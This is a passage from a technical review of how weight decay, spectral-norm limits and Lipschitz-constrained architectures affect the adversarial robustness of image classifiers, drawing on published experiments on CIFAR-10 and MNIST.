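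Some indirect evidence also comes from a ReLU network's local complexity, which measures how densely the regions where the network is linear are packed around the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that local complexity falls late in training while robustness to adversarial examples improves, on both CIFAR-10 and digits. In a network with 1,000 hidden units trained on part of MNIST, this fall seemed to come earlier with heavier decay. Heavier decay might therefore make robustness improve earlier too, but this is much weaker evidence than accuracy under attack measured at each strength of decay.

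### A small network for photographs

Galloway and colleagues reported a benefit from weight decay on CIFAR-10, but their description of the training procedure implies that both networks they compared were also trained adversarially. One network had a decay coefficient of 0.001 and the other had no decay. Both had four layers and 184,800 weights, with no normalization layers, pooling or biases. Training lasted 250 epochs and, from the fiftieth onwards, used perturbations found by seven steps of PGD within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

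Under a 20-step PGD attack with budgets below 16/255, the network with decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate. The largest difference was 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the network without decay did better, but accuracy there was only about 15%. The result is evidence that weight decay can improve the robustness of a small adversarially trained network, but it does not show that weight decay can replace adversarial training.

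The size of the gain is also somewhat uncertain. Both networks were trained with label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, warned that label smoothing can mask gradients and make a gradient-based attack look weaker than it should. If masking made the attack fail more often on one network than on the other, the comparison would overstate that network's relative robustness.

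Galloway and colleagues also tested changes to a limited number of colour values. Weight decay helped at every level of random pixel swapping, but random swaps are a form of noise, so this is weak evidence about the worst case. In a targeted attack, they compared their small network, trained with weight decay, with the much larger adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. With ten source images and up to 1% of the values changed, the attack succeeded 20% of the time on the small network and 33% on the large one. With 100 source images, the figures were 26.9% and 28.4%, so most of the apparent advantage came from the small sample. Even a clear advantage would not have shown that weight decay was responsible, because the two architectures were so different.

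### Four convolutional networks under AutoAttack

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* contains the most informative test of weight decay under standard training. Liang and Huang trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, both without weight decay and with coefficients from 0.00001 to 0.01. They trained each network for 120 epochs using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and an initial learning rate of 0.01, then attacked it with AutoAttack.

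Every network with weight decay had essentially zero robust accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so Liang and Huang reduced the budget to 1/255, which allows each colour value to move by one level out of 256. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at this budget.

| Network | No decay | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4% / 60.2% | 90.2% / 60.3% | 90.1% / 60.6% | 91.7% / 60.5% | 91.6% / 56.3% |
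| ResNet-18 | 93.2% / 37.0% | 92.7% / 40.9% | 93.1% / 33.9% | 94.1% / 33.7% | 94.3% / 28.2% |
| SENet-18 | 93.1% / 35.7% | 92.4% / 34.8% | 93.0% / 37.0% | 93.9% / 32.8% | 94.2% / 23.5% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.8% / 34.8% | 91.3% / 31.0% | 92.3% / 30.0% | 94.4% / 30.3% | 93.6% / 23.7% |

Compared with no decay, the heaviest decay raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points but lowered robust accuracy by 3.9 points for VGG-11, 8.8 for ResNet-18, 12.2 for SENet-18 and 11.1 for RegNetX. If weight decay worked as it does in a linear model, robust accuracy should have risen.

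The decline is uneven, and some of the smaller differences are probably noise. At this learning rate and a typical batch size of 128, a coefficient of 0.00001 would shrink a weight with no other gradient by only about 3% over the whole of training, so the runs at this setting nearly repeat the runs without decay. Yet robust accuracy differed between the two settings by 3.9 points for ResNet-18 and 3.8 for RegNetX, in opposite directions. Changes of about four points, including the fall for VGG-11, may therefore mean little. The falls of 9 to 12 points in the other three networks are less likely to be noise.

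Someone who chose the decay coefficient by clean accuracy would select 0.01 for ResNet-18 and SENet-18, and 0.001 for VGG-11 and RegNetX. Compared with no decay, these choices would lower robust accuracy at 1/255 in every network except VGG-11, where it would be practically unchanged. The coefficient can affect robustness considerably even when clean accuracy barely changes. For SENet-18, clean accuracy varies by only 1.8 points across the table, while robust accuracy varies by 13.5. Pang and colleagues likewise found that clean accuracy is not very sensitive to weight decay under standard training.

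Liang and Huang suggested that a network with limited weights has to give up some smoothness around the data to keep its accuracy, whereas training without the limit may find a solution with small local Lipschitz constants. This is plausible for layers whose scale affects the output. But ResNets, SENets and RegNets normally have batch normalization after their convolutions, where limiting the size of the weights does not rule out any function. In those layers, heavier decay raises the effective learning rate, which could have led training to a less robust solution.

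The sweep also ran only from almost no decay to about twice the usual amount, measured by the learning rate multiplied by the coefficient. That product was 0.0001 at the heaviest setting, compared with 0.00005 in a common recipe that uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.0005. The results show that the amounts of decay people normally use do not make these networks robust, but they do not show what far heavier decay would do to normalized networks.

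### Why the results differ

The size of the perturbation budget explains some of the disagreement. On MNIST, fooling the lightly decayed linear classifier took perturbations with an average $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 was enough to fool the network on nearly every image, and a perturbation of that full size in every pixel has an $\ell_2$ length of only 0.87. If weight decay doubled every margin, which is roughly what the strongest penalty did for the linear MNIST classifiers, an image with an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 1/255 would have a margin of 2/255. An attack at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, would still succeed, so an experiment at that budget could miss a real improvement.

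That cannot be the whole explanation, because robust accuracy in Liang and Huang's sweep fell even at 1/255. A weak attack is also unlikely to explain the drop, because differences in logit size do not easily distort AutoAttack's results.

Depth and normalization are more likely causes, but the experiments do not separate them. The favourable results under standard training come from shallow networks trained on digits, with few or no normalization layers. The negative results come from networks trained on photographs. These have at least eleven layers, and most use batch normalization throughout. A little normalization does not seem to remove the benefit of weight decay in a shallow network, since weight decay also helped the partly normalized network that Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues trained on enlarged digits.

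Removing normalization from a deep network is not enough to make ordinary weight decay effective. Liu, Cui and Chan trained a WideResNet without normalization, and it had almost no robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.03. They tried only one weight decay strength, so heavier decay might have worked better.

A cleaner test would train the same architecture at several depths, with and without normalization, on one dataset. It would cover the full range of decay strengths and repeat each run to measure random variation. It would also report each image's margin, because accuracy at a single large perturbation budget can hide small improvements. None of the experiments described here does all of this, and none uses a vision transformer. The results for convolutional networks may not apply to transformers, because weight decay can directly change how much a transformer block adds to its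 input.

### When heavier decay stops the network from fitting

Galloway and colleagues argued that researchers had dismissed weight decay too early because they would not accept a serious loss of clean accuracy. This objection is reasonable for a linear model, where increasing the decay gradually trades accuracy for robustness. But a deep network without normalization layers may stop fitting the data before it can trade much accuracy for robustness.

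A simple model shows why. Take a bias-free ReLU network with $H$ layers, each with a squared Frobenius norm of $s$, and let only the size of the weights vary. With two classes and the same lead on every example, the training objective is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-a s^{H/2}}\big)+\lambda H s ,$$

where $a$ is the lead when every layer has a norm of 1. If all the weights are zero, the objective is $\log 2$, the loss from guessing. Close to zero, the lead is proportional to $s^{H/2}$ and the penalty to $s$. With more than two layers, the lead vanishes faster than the penalty, so once the weights are small enough, shrinking them further always lowers the objective. In a linear model the lead is proportional to $\sqrt s$, which vanishes more slowly than the penalty, and it is always worth keeping some weight.

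The next table compares a linear model with a ten-layer network. In both, $a$ is set so that a total squared norm of 100 gives a lead of 5. The entries are the values that minimize the objective.

| $\lambda$ | Linear: total squared norm | Linear: lead | Ten layers: total squared norm | Ten layers: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 118 | 5.4 | 110 | 8.2 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 3.5 | 102 | 5.6 |
| 0.007 | 17 | 2.0 | 91 | 3.2 |
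| 0.008 | 15 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ from its lowest value to 0.007 reduces the squared norm of the linear model by 86%, but that of the ten-layer network by only 17%. With slightly more decay, zero weights become the best solution for the deep network. Gradient descent that starts from large weights could keep fitting the data until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.019, because a local minimum remains up to that point. Beyond it, the weights collapse.

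Real training can also change the directions of the weights, which may let the network fit the data with smaller norms. The model still shows how hard it is to reach norms small enough to guarantee robustness. Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network would have needed a roughly thirteenfold reduction in its sum of squared weights, and if only the size of the weights changed, a ten-layer network would stop fitting the data long before that.

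## Do robust networks have small weights, and what does weight decay add to adversarial training?

In the published comparisons, adversarially trained networks have weights about as large as those of standardly trained networks, or larger, so small weights do not seem to be what makes networks robust. Weight decay is still useful in adversarial training because these networks overfit badly, and a well-chosen coefficient can raise robust accuracy by several percentage points.

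### Layer norms in robust networks

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* tests a range of decay strengths and also compares the layers of robust and standard networks. For the comparison, Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of adversarial training: the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), and TRADES. ALP adds a penalty on differences between the logits for a clean image and its perturbed version. TRADES combines the loss on clean images with a penalty on the difference between the clean and perturbed predictions.

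A layer's $\ell_\infty$ norm is the most that any single output can change when every input changes by at most 1. The layer norms in the robust networks were comparable to those in the standard networks or larger, and they were especially large in ResNet-18 and SENet-18. A network can be robust despite large layer norms because they give only a loose upper bound on its sensitivity near the data.

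The size of the difference is harder to interpret. Liang and Huang used an initial learning rate of 0.1 for adversarial training, compared with 0.01 in their weight-decay sweep. If the standard networks came from that sweep, the higher learning rate alone would make the equilibrium norm of scale-invariant weights about 1.8 times as large.

### Norm products and the generalization gap

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in VGG networks. They studied the robust generalization gap, the difference between a network's loss on perturbed test examples and its loss on perturbed training examples. For a fully connected network with $l$ layers of width at most $h$, the main term in their upper bound on this gap grows as

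$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l}M_j}{\sqrt n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the largest input, $n$ is the number of training examples and $M_j$ is a limit on the Frobenius norm of layer $j$. The product of the norms is the same quantity that appears in the weight-based bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The experiments covered 88 VGG networks. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms was larger after adversarial training than after standard training for VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19 on CIFAR-10, and for VGG-16 and 19 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training also left a smaller margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score on the training data, so dividing the product by this margin widens the difference.

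Heavier weight decay did not remove the difference. Xiao and colleagues increased the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.009 in adversarial training, and the smallest norm product they found was $6.01\times10^{12}$, at 0.004, compared with $1.90\times10^{12}$ for standard training. This threefold difference is spread over 11 to 19 layers, so the average layer's norm was only 6% to 11% larger. Training failed at 0.01 according to the main text, but the appendix shows that a network had already stopped learning at 0.009, with 90% error on both training and test examples.

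The bound is too loose to predict the gap. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that its value exceeds $10^9$ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. It also does not explain why robust error generalizes so much worse than clean error. For an adversarially trained VGG-19, the gap between training and test error was 26.34 percentage points on clean images and 58.90 points on perturbed ones. The bound adds the perturbation budget to $B$, which raises the total by only a few percent at 8/255.

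### Do perturbed examples require larger weights?

Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that networks with small weights cannot fit the perturbed training examples, so adversarial training produces larger weights. They say that validating this would take large-scale experiments beyond the scope of their work.

Two observations support the hypothesis. Training error rose with stronger weight decay, as it should if the penalty were ruling out weights that the task needs. Also, among the two-layer networks constructed for orthogonal inputs, the most robust had by far the largest sum of squared weights.

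However, the hypothesis cannot hold for scale-invariant weights, because rescaling them does not change the function the network computes. In those layers, larger gradients are a more likely cause, since adversarial examples are harder to fit, which tends to keep the gradients large. The weights' equilibrium norm is proportional to the square root of the gradient's size, measured at a fixed weight norm, and inversely proportional to the fourth root of the decay coefficient.

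Suppose the VGG networks had batch normalization, as many CIFAR-10 versions do, and the standard network used a decay coefficient of 0.0005, as most of the runs did. Gradients three to four times as large in adversarial training would then explain why the adversarially trained network had larger norms even with a coefficient of 0.004. Training both kinds of network with every weight vector fixed at the same length would help separate the two explanations. If adversarial training still fitted its examples equally well, larger weights would not be necessary.

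### Robust overfitting

In standard training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test set falls after a certain point, while robust accuracy on the training set continues to rise. They called this robust overfitting.

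On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. This decline is weaker at small budgets, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is much less pronounced on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

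Clean accuracy does not reveal the problem. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) notes that clean accuracy keeps improving on both the training and test sets. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the network still classifies the affected test images correctly when they are unperturbed, but they lie closer to the decision boundary than before.

Penalizing the weights is a classical remedy for overfitting, so Rice and colleagues tested L1 and L2 penalties alongside other methods. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack. The first column is the highest value reached during training, and the second is the average over the last five epochs. For early stopping, the second column instead gives the accuracy of the checkpoint that performed best on 1,000 held-out images.

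| Method | Best during training | Final |
|---|---|---|
| early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| L1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| L2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| mixup (training on blends of two images) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

With the L2 penalty, robust accuracy peaked only 0.3 points higher than with early stopping, and it still fell by 8.8 points afterward. Stronger penalties could prevent the fall, but they restricted the network so much that it was less robust overall. Rice and colleagues tried L2 coefficients spaced by factors of ten, starting at 0.0005, so they could have missed a better value in between. They also report the best coefficient as 0.005 in a figure caption but 0.05 in the text.

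Extra images helped much more, raising peak robust accuracy by 6.5 points over early stopping. But final accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch, so its average was no better than early stopping. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* found that 500,000 extra images eliminated robust overfitting.

### A small gap is not robustness

Weight decay narrows the robust generalization gap, as Xiao and colleagues found when they compared adversarial training with and without it for VGG-16 and VGG-19. But these results for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 show that the gap can also be small because the network performs badly on the training set.

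| Training | Robust training error | Robust test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| adversarial | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |
| adversarial, decay of 0.009 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The standard network has no gap because the attack succeeds on every image, and the heavily decayed network has none because it does no better than random guessing among the ten classes. Only the network with the large gap is usefully robust, with about 41% robust accuracy on the test set.

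In the appendix's sweep, the gap was smallest at coefficients between 0.003 and 0.007, which are 6 to 14 times larger than the 0.0005 that Xiao and colleagues found best for robust accuracy. A good coefficient therefore has to limit overfitting while still letting the network fit the perturbed training examples. The attack in the training objective supplies those examples, and fitting them is what makes the network robust.

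### Choosing the coefficient

Within that range, the choice of weight decay coefficient matters a lot. Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 and found three coefficients in use: 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. They trained Wide ResNets with each and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD. Robust accuracy in the table is under AutoAttack at 8/255.

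| Network | Decay coefficient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 47.58% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 49.03% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 53.26% |

Raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added more than five points of robust accuracy to each network and changed clean accuracy by less than one point. With TRADES at the same budget, raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added between 2.3 and 3.8 points across the two networks. The same change added only 1.1 and 1.4 points in two forms of adversarial training that need less compute. These gains are as large as many that researchers have credited to new methods, so comparing methods that use different decay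 coefficients can be misleading.

Part of the benefit comes from delaying robust overfitting, which began earlier with smaller coefficients. But a coefficient of 0.0005 still gave the best robustness when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began, so the delay cannot explain all of it. In their cross-section plots of the decision boundary, the larger coefficient gave wider margins around the example images.

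Wide ResNets use batch normalization, so smaller weights alone cannot have widened these margins. At a fixed learning rate, increasing weight decay fivefold makes scale-invariant weights rotate about 2.2 times as far per step at equilibrium. The effective learning rate may therefore explain much of the gain, but Pang and colleagues did not hold it constant while varying decay. The best coefficient also depends on the architecture, since a ResNet-18 with certain other activation functions, such as tanh, did much worse at 0.0005 than at 0.00005.

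### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, proposed changing the coefficient at every step. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the adversarial cross-entropy loss, their coefficient is

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|w_t\|},$$

where both norms cover all the weights of the network. The update is then

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,(g_t+\bar\lambda_t w_t),\qquad \bar\lambda_t=0.1\,\bar\lambda_{t-1}+0.9\,\lambda_t .$$

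The average $\bar\lambda_t$ only smooths out fluctuations. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}=0.022$, weight decay moves the weights about 2.2% as far as the gradient step does at each update. Decay is therefore stronger when the gradient is larger, whereas a fixed coefficient does not depend on the gradient.

They tuned fixed and adaptive decay separately on a WideResNet-28-10 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255.

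| Dataset | Decay | Weight norm | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | fixed, 0.00089 | 35.58 | 84.31% | 45.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | adaptive, 0.022 | 7.11 | 87.08% | 50.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | fixed, 0.0005 | 51.32 | 60.15% | 22.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | adaptive, 0.022 | 13.41 | 61.39% | 27.15% |

Ghiasi and colleagues describe these as relative improvements of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, which are 4.8 and 4.6 percentage points in absolute terms. The paper's text gives 5.08 points for CIFAR-100, which does not match the accuracies in its table.

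The fixed-decay baseline looks weak. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% on CIFAR-10 with a fixed coefficient, two points above the adaptive result, though their network was somewhat deeper and Ghiasi and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images for validation. On CIFAR-100, adaptive decay's advantage shrank to 3.2 points, or 12%, when Ghiasi and colleagues retuned the fixed coefficient and used ASAM, an optimizer that searches for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

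The adaptively decayed networks have much smaller weights, but the reported training losses suggest that their robustness comes from reduced overfitting rather than from the small weights themselves. Ghiasi and colleagues report the sum of the adversarial cross-entropy and the ordinary L2 penalty for each network. Subtracting the penalty leaves a cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 of about 0.01 with fixed decay and 1.47 with adaptive decay, so only the network with fixed decay had fitted its perturbed training examples almost perfectly. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the cross-entropy was about 0.02 with fixed decay and 0.06 with adaptive decay.

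Adaptive decay also changes the effective learning rate. In scale-invariant layers trained with plain gradient descent, gradient steps increase the weight norm and decay reduces it. The two effects balance when the weights rotate by $2\lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}$ per step, or 0.044 radians here. The fixed coefficient for CIFAR-10 gives 0.013 radians at a learning rate of 0.1. With adaptive decay, the equilibrium angle does not depend on the learning rate, which may be why Ghiasi and colleagues found their method less sensitive to it.

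### Current recipes

A fixed weight decay of 0.0005 remains the usual choice for convolutional networks in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it for three adversarial training methods, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it for every method it compares on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *ExGrad* (2026) also uses it, and its plain adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10 gives 51.84% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to Pang and colleagues' 2020 result.

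Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use a weight decay of 0.0005 for Wide ResNets, but they use 0.5 for a vision transformer trained with the Lion optimizer. The two coefficients are not directly comparable, because the shrinkage per step also depends on the learning rate, and Lion normally needs a much lower learning rate. They regard training on large numbers of synthetic images from a diffusion model as arguably the most effective remedy so far for robust overfitting.

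Standard training often uses the same weight decay coefficient as adversarial training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses 0.0005 for both its standard and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, so the coefficient cannot account for any difference in robustness between them.

Weight decay also cannot make up for a training attack that is too weak. Adversarial training with a one-step attack takes little compute, but the network can suddenly lose its resistance to nearly all stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting to distinguish it from robust overfitting, in which robustness declines gradually. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) tried an L2 penalty as a simple remedy, but the network still lost its robustness late in training.

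## Would penalizing a better-chosen norm restore the equivalence?

A better-chosen norm restores part of the equivalence. Limiting each layer's spectral norm and using a suitable activation can guarantee a useful input-space margin, which ordinary weight decay almost never does. But a penalty that matches adversarial training has to depend on the input gradient at the training examples, which cannot be computed from the weights alone.

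### Penalizing the largest singular value

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalizing an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant but did not test the penalty. They computed bounds from 2.75 to 11 for AlexNet's eight layers. The product of these bounds is about 793,000, leaving aside the contrast-normalization layers.

Yoshida and Miyato later turned the idea into a practical method, which Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, describe. It adds the squared spectral norms to the loss:

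$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\frac\lambda2\sum_{k=1}^{H}\|W_k\|_2^2 .$$

The power method finds each spectral norm. It starts from a random vector and multiplies it alternately by $W_k$ and $W_k^\top$, rescaling it to length 1 each time, until it points in the direction the layer stretches most. One round per training step is usually enough, because the weights change little between steps.

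The spectral penalty shrinks only the largest singular value, whereas weight decay shrinks all of them by the same proportion. Other methods impose a hard limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. The table applies each method to a layer with singular values of 4, 2 and 0.5.

| Method | Singular values afterwards |
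|---|---|
| weight decay, one step of 10% | 3.6, 1.8, 0.45 |
| spectral penalty, one step of 10% | 3.6, 2, 0.5 |
| spectral normalization (divide the matrix by its spectral norm) | 1, 0.5, 0.125 |
| spectral cap at 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| projection onto orthogonal matrices | 1, 1, 1 |

All the methods below weight decay act on the spectral norm directly, so they avoid the slack between the Frobenius and spectral norms.

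A soft spectral penalty still has weight decay's other problems. For a given product $P$ of the layers' spectral norms, the smallest possible sum of their squares is $HP^{2/H}$, which grows as slowly with $P$ in a deep network as the weight-decay penalty does. Normalization layers also cancel the scale of the weights, whichever norm the penalty uses. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) looked at four methods that control the product of the layer norms and found that only one accounted for batch normalization.

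A hard limit on each layer's spectral norm does more than a penalty. If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and no normalization layer undoes this, the Lipschitz constant of the lead is at most $\sqrt2$ at any depth, and training can't raise the lead by increasing that bound. A lead of 1 then certifies an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.71, and a lead of 2 certifies a radius of 1.41.

### Parseval networks

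Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept the layers nearly orthogonal during training. After each gradient step, they applied the update

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W ,$$

which changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $(1+\beta)\sigma-\beta\sigma^3$. Values somewhat above 1 fall, values below 1 rise, and 1 stays where it is. With $\beta=0.0003$, the setting for CIFAR-10, a small deviation from 1 halves in about 1,150 steps if nothing else acts on it, and training lasted about 78,000 steps.

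*Parseval Networks* also changes the residual connections. A block that adds its input to the output of its layers can double a perturbation even if the layers never enlarge one. Cisse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, the convex aggregation that Liu, Cui and Chan later borrowed. *Parseval Networks* kept ordinary weight decay only on the last layer, where it works much as it does in a linear model. Because the hidden layers cannot enlarge a perturbation, the norm of the last layer's weights limits how much the output can change. This limit is only an upper bound, because an attacker who perturbs the image cannot move the last layer's features in every direction.

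The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents the orthogonality penalty as ensuring spectral norms of at most 1. In practice the update only brings them close to 1, and small errors can multiply across layers. If each of 28 layers had a spectral norm of 1.02, their product would be 1.74.

Cisse and colleagues compared Parseval training with weight decay on a WideResNet-28-10. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient sign method, with perturbation length as a percentage of the image's length. Adversarial training used one-step perturbations of half the examples in each batch.

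| Training | Clean | 0.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight decay | 95.63% | 90.16% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| near-orthogonal layers only | 95.82% | 91.85% | 78.79% | 61.38% |
| near-orthogonal layers and weighted averages | 96.28% | 93.03% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| adversarial, weight decay | 95.49% | 91.17% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| adversarial, near-orthogonal layers and weighted averages | 96.08% | 92.51% | 86.89% | 84.53% |

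The full Parseval method gained 5.1 points of accuracy over weight decay at 1% perturbation and 1.9 points at 2.2%. Near-orthogonal layers alone were almost six points worse than weight decay at the largest perturbation. Adversarial training gained twice as much as the full method at 1% and more than nine times as much at 2.2%. On CIFAR-100, the Parseval gain at 1% was larger, from 44.62% to 55.41%. Adversarial training with weight decay reached 56.71%.

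These figures probably overstate the robustness of every network in the table. The largest perturbation corresponds to an $\ell_\infty$ budget of roughly 1/255 to 3/255, depending on whether Cisse and colleagues measured the images before or after standardizing them. At about 2/255, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues found only 14.9% accuracy for a batch-normalized network of the same architecture, using PGD instead of a one-step attack. The adversarially trained networks were also tested with the same kind of one-step attack used in their training.

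Parseval training did spread the activations across many more dimensions. In a fully connected network trained with weight decay, 0.5% of the fourth layer's dimensions captured 99% of the variance in its activations. In the Parseval network, it took 56% of the dimensions. Near-orthogonal layers thus remove much of weight decay's preference for low rank, so the remaining fragility must have other causes.

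### Functions that layer-wise limits exclude

A small global Lipschitz constant does not by itself prevent a network from being accurate and robust. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that if all examples from different classes are more than $c$ apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of $2/c$ classifies them correctly under every perturbation smaller than $c/2$. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 away from the nearest image of another class in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In principle, a function with a Lipschitz constant of about 5 could protect those images against perturbations of up to 0.196, or 50/255. The function in the proof memorizes the examples and would probably generalize poorly.

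However, a ReLU network may be unable to represent such a function while keeping the product of its layer norms small. For example, the absolute value $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. The first layer has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1, but the second sums two units and has a norm of 2, so the product is 2.

Huster and colleagues proved that no other choice of weights avoids this. Their bound applies to the network's score along any straight line through the input space, parameterized so that no coordinate changes faster than the position on the line. The sizes of all the changes in its slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most $2k$, where $k$ is the product of the layers' $\ell_\infty$ norms. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and the ends contribute 1 each, so $k$ must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes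 of 1 and −1 and ten turns needs $k\ge11$, although its Lipschitz constant is still 1. A sine wave that continues forever would need an infinite $k$.

A penalty on $k$ therefore discourages bends in a function, even when they would not make it steeper. A robust classifier may need many bends because it has to stay flat near the examples and change quickly between them.

Huster and colleagues also extend the limit to spectral norms, using the inequality $\|W\|_2\le\|W\|_\infty$. This inequality fails for some matrices. For example, a column of two ones has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. Spectral limits do restrict ReLU networks, but proving this requires a different argument.

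Huster and colleagues penalized the product of the layer norms in a network with 500 hidden units trained on MNIST. The penalty enlarged the region in which they could certify predictions, but stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging that region. The same happened on the training data, so the network was underfitting. Adding layers helped little under an $\ell_2$ penalty, and deeper networks were hard to train under an $\ell_\infty$ penalty.

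A tighter bound on the whole function loosens the restriction. For two layers and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, one can take the worst case over all patterns of active units,

$$\max_{s\in\{0,1\}^h}\|W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_1\|_\infty ,$$

where $h$ is the number of hidden units. For $|x|$ this gives the correct value of 1, because the slopes of the two units cancel when both are active. Huster and colleagues obtained better certificates on MNIST with a computable upper bound on this quantity, and the resulting network bent more than the layer-wise limit would have allowed. But the bound still counts patterns of active units that no input can produce, so it too becomes arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

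For deeper networks, *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) builds the convex optimization of Fazlyab and colleagues into training. The method alternates between reducing the loss and adjusting a copy of the weights to satisfy the Lipschitz bound, and it can either penalize the bound or enforce a chosen value. Every iteration requires solving a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices that takes a lot of computation for large networks. Pauli and colleagues also found that the most accurate variant of Fazlyab and colleagues' method is invalid, though the less accurate variants remain valid. On a network with two hidden units that closely approximates a cosine, whose slope reaches 1, the most accurate variant accepts arbitrarily small Lipschitz constants.

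### Activations that preserve the gradient

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, traced the restriction on spectrally limited networks to the activation function. If every spectral norm is at most 1, no layer can lengthen the input gradient as it is computed backwards through the network, and a ReLU shortens it whenever it blocks a nonzero component. They proved that if such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, its score must be a linear function of the input. The result covers every activation that acts on one unit at a time, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1.

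Their replacement, GroupSort, divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, the larger value goes to one output and the smaller to the other. Sorting only rearranges values, so the gradient keeps its length.

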